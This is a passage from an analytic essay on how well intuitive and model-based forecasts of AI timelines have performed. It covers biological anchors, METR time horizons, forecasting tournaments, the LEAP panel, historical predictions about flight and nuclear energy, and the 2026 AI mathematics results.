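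Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. Later experience partly supports the objection, since developers have trained systems with more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times the lifetime figure, without producing transformative AI. Cotra, however, had adjusted that anchor upwards because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children.

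Cotra's projection of what developers could afford was too cautious. In the simplified version, the raw computation used in training grows about 1.9-fold a year, well below the four- to sixfold growth in the RAND review. At a fourfold rate, developers would reach 10³⁴ in about 2034, but a single training run would cost more than $400 billion within about five and a half years, so this pace can't last long. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

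In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) accepted most of the criticisms. He thought developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that computation was probably not the only major obstacle. Finding suitable data and a way to let a system practise the hardest tasks could take much longer. A breakthrough in algorithms could also mean that the calculation was too pessimistic.

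Karnofsky defended the method as a way to decide which probabilities are reasonable. Cotra's projections implied that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2060 even if the requirement were very large, and by then they would have had 40 years to work on everything else. Karnofsky therefore had trouble seeing how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 below 25% or above 75%. His limits were 10% and 50% for 2036, and one third and 90% for 2100.

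These limits are less secure than the bound on rockets. The rocket equation shows that a rocket with enough exhaust speed and fuel will reach orbit, but nobody had shown that enough computation would produce transformative AI. Karnofsky also reached his 50% probability for 2060 by judgement. He said he would be "mildly surprised" if such AI had not arrived by then, which to him usually means 60–65%, but lowered the figure because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. The calculation still makes a near-zero probability for 2060 hard to defend, because anyone who gives one must name a different obstacle and explain why it will last for decades.

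In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that there were now several plausible routes to powerful AI within 15 years. Karnofsky replied that people could have listed several routes in 1970 and 1990 too. He added that GPT-3, a language model within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's size, had been out for over a year and nobody had got it to do anything much like a job. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which bases its forecasts mainly on what AI systems can already do.

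### Measuring the length of tasks

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's best-known measurement replaces computation with a quantity closer to useful work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each AI system they then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to that time. The curve has this form:

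chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. The exponent *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.85, an AI with a five-hour horizon reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour or less. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can reliably do five-hour tasks.

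If horizons double every seven months, a five-hour horizon at the end of 2025 grows to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in late 2028. Progress has already been faster than such forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March she expected the longest horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

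The measurement was already very imprecise. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

Cotra also doubts that the scale means much beyond a few weeks. A team can divide up most year-long software projects, though it can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If an AI can reliably do two weeks of work, a group of AIs might therefore be able to do a project of any length. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on.

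The scale is also uneven at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability.

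The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's task set. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's set.

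Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap. He extrapolates METR's trend to September 2026 and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This is 133 times the estimate he takes from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes of human work) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). He discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal, because if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no AI can reach 80% overall. The internal data are a useful warning about messy work, but a poor estimate of the size of the gap until someone removes the impossible tasks.

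METR has started to measure messy work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results for tasks that matter to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

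### The latest forecasts from these models

The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group gave the most weight to a different quantity, how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1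 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 4% faster, the same calculation would give early 2030.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts after a METR study of AI research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The group calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able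 to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In January 2026, one of the group's forecasters had a median forecast of 2035 for a similar milestone.

The group's separate methods gave somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating what staff say about their own speed-up gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027. The group's main model, limited to simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gave February 2027.

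That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The forecasters' own August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. This surprise is evidence against the model, but also some evidence against the estimate. Suppose METR's methods would produce this estimate 80% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it was not. Someone who starts at 4% should then raise their probability to only 25%. The forecasters may have good reason to trust METR more than their own model, but their dates depend heavily on that choice.

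### An analysis that ends near zero

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025 first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", by contrast puts the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2032 at much less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. Its central premise is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even on very generous assumptions, a professional player needs 23 years, so people learn the game about 2,600 times as fast.

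The writer then gives five reasons why AI companies cannot make up the difference with more data and computation:

- Toby Ord calculated that expanding one kind of training by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's yearly electricity.
- AI cannot learn from video nearly as well as it learns from text.
- For many skills, such as psychotherapy, there are hardly any records to learn from.
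- Real work keeps changing, so a system that learns slowly will always be out of date.
- In trillions of words of output, no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

This is a real analysis with premises others can examine, but it doesn't support so low a number. The writer names computation as a limiting quantity but doesn't estimate how much AGI needs, and admits to having given no thought to how to calculate it. Like Newcomb, the writer had found a serious obstacle to one approach. Ord's result applies to one method of training, and a commenter pointed out that much recent progress had come from better algorithms.

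*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* says only that we have no idea when researchers will solve the problem of learning from video. Someone who has no idea when that will happen can't also be 99.9% sure that it will take more than seven years. If four independent problems each have a 10% chance of being solved in that time, the chance that all four are solved is 1 in 10,000, but if each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. In a related discussion, a critic asked why an entirely new method could not go from first papers to AGI in seven years, when language models had come so far since 2018. The writer answered that this view was an intuition from watching the field. The estimate therefore depended on an unchecked judgement about every route except the one the writer had analysed.

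A commenter who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its panel of experts and superforecasters had given a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030 a median probability of 23%. His own estimate was perhaps 2–3%, at least 200 times the writer's figure. The writer answered that the scenario was less likely than President Kennedy turning out to be still alive.

Some later evidence counts clearly against the post. AI systems have since settled well-known open problems in mathematics, so the claim that they cannot produce new ideas is false. The writer considered the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, perhaps the only informative benchmarks of progress towards AGI. The best AI scores on the second version were below 30% in late 2025 and rose far above that in 2026. The writer also expected AI companies' valuations to crash and told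 readers to treat a crash as evidence. Instead, Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had just had a blockbuster stock-market launch.

The premise about learning quickly from experience has held up better. METR's finding that AI still designs poor evaluations is consistent with it, since people learn that kind of judgement from a few slow, ambiguous results. One could still reasonably think AGI by 2032 unlikely for this reason. But if the new evidence is even 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it does not, a prior of 1 in 10,000 should have risen to about 1 in 500.

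### What makes an analysis checkable

Other people could correct Newcomb and Bickerton because both wrote down their premises. An analyst who says only that a technology faces "fundamental barriers" gives critics no premise or estimate to check. An analyst can make an analysis checkable by stating its premises, naming the quantity that limits the technology, and estimating how much of that quantity the technology needs and how much is available.

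An analysis of fundamentals also specifies in advance which observations would change its conclusion. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest two, which are systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should make people revise forecasts that put AGI far away. Such conditions need precise wording. Cotra reported in March 2026 that AI agents had already written programs, such as a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. The tasks were unusually well specified, so readers could disagree about whether the first condition had been met.

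To be useful, the observation should also come well before the technology does. Someone who gives AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by 2032 could name an ability they expect AI to lack for the next two years, such as learning an unfamiliar job from a week's instruction as well as a new employee does. Suppose they think AI has a 50% chance of gaining that ability within those two years if AGI will arrive by 2032, and a 1% chance if it won't. If AI does gain the ability in that time, they should raise their probability of AGI by 2032 to about 5%.

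## How intuitive and analytic forecasts have performed

We can also judge ways of forecasting by their past results. The most commonly cited evidence is a handful of stories about experts who dismissed a technology shortly before someone built it. Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky both cite flight and nuclear energy. The nuclear story is especially useful because one of the experts gave a number.

### Nuclear energy

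Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in September 1933 because experiments in his laboratory had used far more energy than they produced. Physicists there had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released a lot of energy. But a nucleus is tiny and repels protons, so nearly all of them missed.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. It irritated him, and he soon thought of another route. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each of those could set off another reaction, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent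 in 1934, although he did not know whether any element behaved this way.

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi how likely a chain reaction was. Fermi called it a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor.

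Rutherford's mistake resembles those of the sceptics about flight. He was right about protons but applied the result to every way of releasing atomic energy. Unlike Newcomb, he could not have found his mistake with a better calculation, because nobody yet knew that uranium could split.

Fermi's 10% estimate is harder to fault, because it was far from a near-zero prior and one unlikely event happening doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Yudkowsky had criticised it, but partly withdrew his criticism in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. Someone had persuaded him that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. If the Earth had contained much less of it, Fermi's doubts might have proved right. Yudkowsky still could not see why Fermi chose 10% rather than 2% or 50%.

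Fermi's phrase "remote possibility" was more misleading than his estimate of 10%. Most people who heard only the phrase would have taken it to mean much less than that, and thought him far more doubtful than he was.

### Stories chosen because they went wrong

Critics reply that these stories are few, that people chose them because the forecasts went wrong, and that some of the details are doubtful. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard found the answer the morning after Rutherford's speech, but he acknowledges in a footnote that it may have taken longer. He also mentions that Rutherford may have played down atomic energy on purpose. Wilbur Wright's statement that flight was fifty years away comes from his own recollection, years later, of a private remark to his brother.

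Some examples of mistaken pessimism become less convincing when someone checks the source. In the discussion of *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a reader listed Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of information retrieval, among those who had wrongly denied in 1960 that machines could play chess. Another reader looked up the context and found that Taube thought playing chess included having something like a human player's experience, such as seeing how the pieces relate in space. That may be a poor argument, but a program that beats grandmasters does not refute it. The first reader then marked the example as apparently wrong.

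Selection is the more serious problem. Suppose experts have confidently ruled out 1,000 technologies. If they are wrong 1% of the time, about ten of those technologies arrived anyway, and someone looking for four good stories will almost certainly find them. The search would be just as sure to succeed if experts were wrong half the time, so finding four stories hardly helps us choose between the two error rates. If someone had instead drawn four denials at random and all four had proved wrong, the Bayes factor in favour of the 50% error rate would be about 6 million.

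The same stories are strong evidence against a near-zero error rate. If experts are wrong only once in 10,000 denials, we should expect 0.1 failures among 1,000 denials, and the chance of four or more is about 1 in 260,000. Nobody has counted the denials, but four failures would fit that rate only if there had been about 40,000 comparable ones. An expert's confident denial therefore does not by itself justify a probability of 1 in 10,000.

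A similar argument starts from the technologies. Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons would probably both be on a list of the 100 most important inventions. If both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of the inventions on that list did, regardless of how we came to hear about those two. Nuclear weapons are a less clear example, because the wartime bomb projects were secret and the public couldn't follow their progress.

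Critics also point out that Szilard had his idea because Rutherford's speech annoyed him, so the timing was less coincidental than it seems. This does not make the forecast look any better. Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would help start the work that refuted it.

### Denials that held and promises that failed

Many confident denials have held up. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. Yudkowsky's examples are Uri Geller, who claimed to bend spoons with his mind, and hydrino theory, which says that hydrogen can release energy by dropping below what physicists regard as its lowest energy state. Well-tested physics counts against every hydrino device and every perpetual motion machine.

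Even a careful analysis can fail if the physics is incomplete. Yudkowsky cites Lord Kelvin, who combined several lines of evidence and estimated that the Sun was around 60 million years old. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and its energy comes from nuclear fusion, which nobody in Kelvin's time knew about.

Technology has also disappointed many optimists, and forecasts about space travel have erred in both directions. Prosecutors had once called the radio inventor Lee de Forest's forecast of transatlantic speech absurd, but in early 1957 he himself said that people would never reach the Moon "regardless of all future scientific advances". According to Natural History magazine, expectations swung the other way after Sputnik. In January 1967 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that most experts thought people could land on Mars by 1985. A month later, *The Futurist* published a RAND Corporation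 forecast that gave a 60% chance of a crewed lunar base by 1986. In 1980 the rocket engineer Robert Truax predicted that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, but the actual number was three.

The RAND forecast was not necessarily bad, since events with a 60% chance should fail to happen 40% of the time. Truax was wrong by a factor of about 17,000. The technology for a lunar base was much closer in 1967 than the technology for a flight to the Moon had been in 1940, but the forecasters assumed that funding would continue. Natural History argues that only war, greed and the celebration of royal or religious power have ever motivated people to fund projects on this scale, and that the United States lost its main motive once it had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon.

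### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

To measure how often forecasters are right, we need a list of forecasts that someone wrote down in advance and others scored in full, rather than stories like these. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016) reports how they turned out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

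The scores come from a 2002 study by Richard Albright, who asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale, from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

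Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser rejects a milder reading, in which they meant only that most of the items had a good chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and its wording implies that these had chances of between about 17% and 83%. Each of the first hundred should therefore have had a chance of more than 83%.

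On that reading they were badly overconfident. Giving all 100 forecasts a probability of 92.5% would have earned an average logarithmic score of −1.46, worse than the −0.69 from giving each one 50%. Giving each one 1% would have scored worse still, at −2.08.

Muehlhauser lists several reasons for caution. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so we can't tell how many of the successes were obvious. Many forecasts were vague, and the judges differed greatly in how many they accepted. Kahn and Wiener also said their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. The list is also not a fair test of Davidson's method for setting priors, because Kahn and Wiener included only innovations they already thought likely.

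A third list in the book bears more directly on near-zero priors. It contains ten "radical possibilities", such as antigravity and interstellar travel, which Kahn and Wiener did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". None of them happened by then, but ten forecasts are a small sample. If each possibility had a 10% chance and they were independent, there would still have been a 35% chance that none would happen.

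### Expert judgement against cost models

Energy technology allows a more direct comparison between judgement and explicit models, because experts have often estimated future costs in numbers. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), by Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues, compares experts' past forecasts for six technologies, and forecasts from simple statistical models, with actual costs in 2019. The model forecasts used only the data available at various past dates. Some of the models tied cost to total production, as Wright's law does, and others tied it to the passage of time.

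The models did better overall. Their middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were more likely to contain those costs. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

Six technologies from one sector are a small sample, and the forecast errors are probably correlated. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes lowered costs across the sector. Neither the expert forecasts nor a model fitted to earlier data fully accounted for this. The result supports using a measured trend where one exists, but there were trends to measure here only because all six technologies already worked.

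### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The forecasts therefore combined intuition with analysis, and the tournament compared groups of people more than it compared forecasting methods.

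By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three asked about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

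| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. About one in 43 of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen. If she made 38 independent forecasts of 2.3%, the chance that at least one would come true is 59%, and a search of her record for the worst miss would probably find something like the olympiad. A forecast of 2.3% is also not near zero. The experts' 8.6% fits the result better, but only by a factor of 3.7.

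Together, the four results are at least as surprising as the olympiad result alone, and probably much more so. If they were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 500. But they all depended on the same general progress in language models. If that dependence were so strong that olympiad gold always brought the other three with it, the chance of all four would be 2.3%. The results suggest that the forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve, and long-range forecasts of AI depend on the same judgement.

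Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

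Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

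The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A "no change" rule looks good on such questions as long as nothing radical happens. Someone who predicted every January from 1850 that nobody would fly a powered aeroplane that year would have been right 53 times before being wrong in 1903.

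### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now also surveys a standing panel, LEAP, every month to record what people expect from AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has more than 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters, and the institute compares their answers with the public's.

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a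 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both groups' probabilities for the next few decades are well above near-zero.

Panellists had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. They rated its expected importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The next wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

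For one short-term question in the eighth wave, panellists forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what the long-run trend of doubling every seven months would give. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress had become faster than the trend the experts had in effect extrapolated.

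Critics have found problems with some of the panel's questions. One question from 2025 was which of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate or rapid) would best match reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view, and listing two faster scenarios may have made faster progress seem more likely. An institute staff member replied that choosing the "best match" allowed for outcomes outside the range, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this.

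A second fault was that the institute first reported the answers as probabilities, although the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and someone who thinks that share is only slightly more likely than not would both answer 23%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out. The 23% that a commenter quoted against the near-zero AGI forecast of November 2025 came from this question, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

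People also disagree about how to summarise the panel's answers. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest here.

### Who came closest on recent AI progress

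In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Todd chose which forecasts to score, but he included his own from March 2025, which also underestimated progress.

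Detailed analytic forecasts have erred in the other direction. The *AI 2027* scenario included many numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months. This error is moderate, and much smaller than that of anyone who gave such developments practically no chance. But the scenario's boldest predictions are for 2027 and later, and doing well in the first year does not guarantee that they will be accurate.

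These results suggest a ranking of approaches to short-range AI forecasting, although the sample is small and progress was unusually fast in this period. Knowledge of the field helped, and superforecasters' general skill did not make up for lacking it, perhaps because they had learned on political questions, where expecting little change is usually right. Extrapolating a trend was a good start, but it too underestimated progress when the pace increased. The ranking might well have been different between 1974 and 1990, when AI progressed slowly and sceptics' forecasts were more accurate.

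### Forecasts made before the AI mathematics results of 2026

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that many people had cited as examples of what it would not be able to do for a long time. Several groups had recorded forecasts beforehand, so the results are a good test of those forecasts.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for each of seven of the best-known problems in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve it. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

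Many forecasters who gave low probabilities used base rates. One of the seven problems had been solved in the 25 years since the prize began, or one solution in about 153 problem-years, counting three years for the solved problem and 25 for each of the other six. At that rate, the chance that someone would solve at least one of the remaining six in the next five years was about 18%. But most of the problems are much older than the prize. If we count about a century for each of the seven, the chance drops to about 4%. Both figures include solutions by anyone, so they should have been too high as forecasts of AI's contribution, unless AI was about to make solutions much more frequent.

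High forecasters pointed to rapid progress on easier mathematics and to a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, within a year or a year and a half. Low forecasters answered that olympiad questions can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while these problems need new concepts. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026, about twenty months after Hassabis's remark, DeepMind's rival OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

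The panel's question was partly about the prize rules, though. In Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute must accept the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, with Hassabis's statement weighing most in his forecasts. Since the solution appeared in September 2026, the institute cannot accept it before late 2028. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score very well, although AI produced the solution in time. A reader who took the 2% as his view of AI's ability would have been badly misled.

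Other forecasters asked about AI's ability more directly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* covered the period up to July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave a median chance of 1%, and they were right by about fourteen months. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result. The median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030, but only 17 people had contributed.

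Two months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs.

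Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as early as 2026. In July 2025 the Metaculus page *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) also showed the site's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, which had a median of April 2044 and a middle 50% range of June 2030 to February 2075. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the median was still 2035 a few days before the announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

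These forecasts predicted dates that were much too late, but they did not amount to a near-zero prior. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the median from the July 2025 forecast implies about a 5% chance of a proof by 20 November 2026. The same forecast gave a 25% chance of a proof by June 2030, which implies about 8% by the November date. Events with such probabilities happen fairly often. The surprise counts for more because it came soon after Navier–Stokes and the tournament's four misses, all in the same direction.

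Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies a 0.84% chance for 40 days, assuming a constant chance that reaches 50% in nine years. Claude's figure was about 17 times lower than that, and the Metaculus forecast was already far too cautious. Claude's biggest mistake, as it recognised afterwards, was to ignore that the question was evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof within 40 days when they have just heard of one.

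Some people who followed the field closely were less sure the wait would be long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker version. He wrote this after the announcement, so it deserves some of the same caution as Wilbur Wright's recollection.

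The proof then raised a prediction market's probability that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. An update that large requires a Bayes factor of at least 19. Mowshowitz thinks the old probability was too low and the new one is too high.

The result's implications for AGI are less clear. Häggström discusses the suggestion that the hypothesis was just easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, replied that finding far better AI algorithms may then also be easier than everyone thinks. His reply is somewhat persuasive, since nobody can say in advance which hard problems will turn out to be easy. But a computer can check a proof completely, and much of the work that AGI would have to do can't be checked that way. A mathematical result therefore raises the probability of AI that excels at checkable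 research more than the probability of AI that can run a hospital.

### Why the record hardly tests near-zero priors

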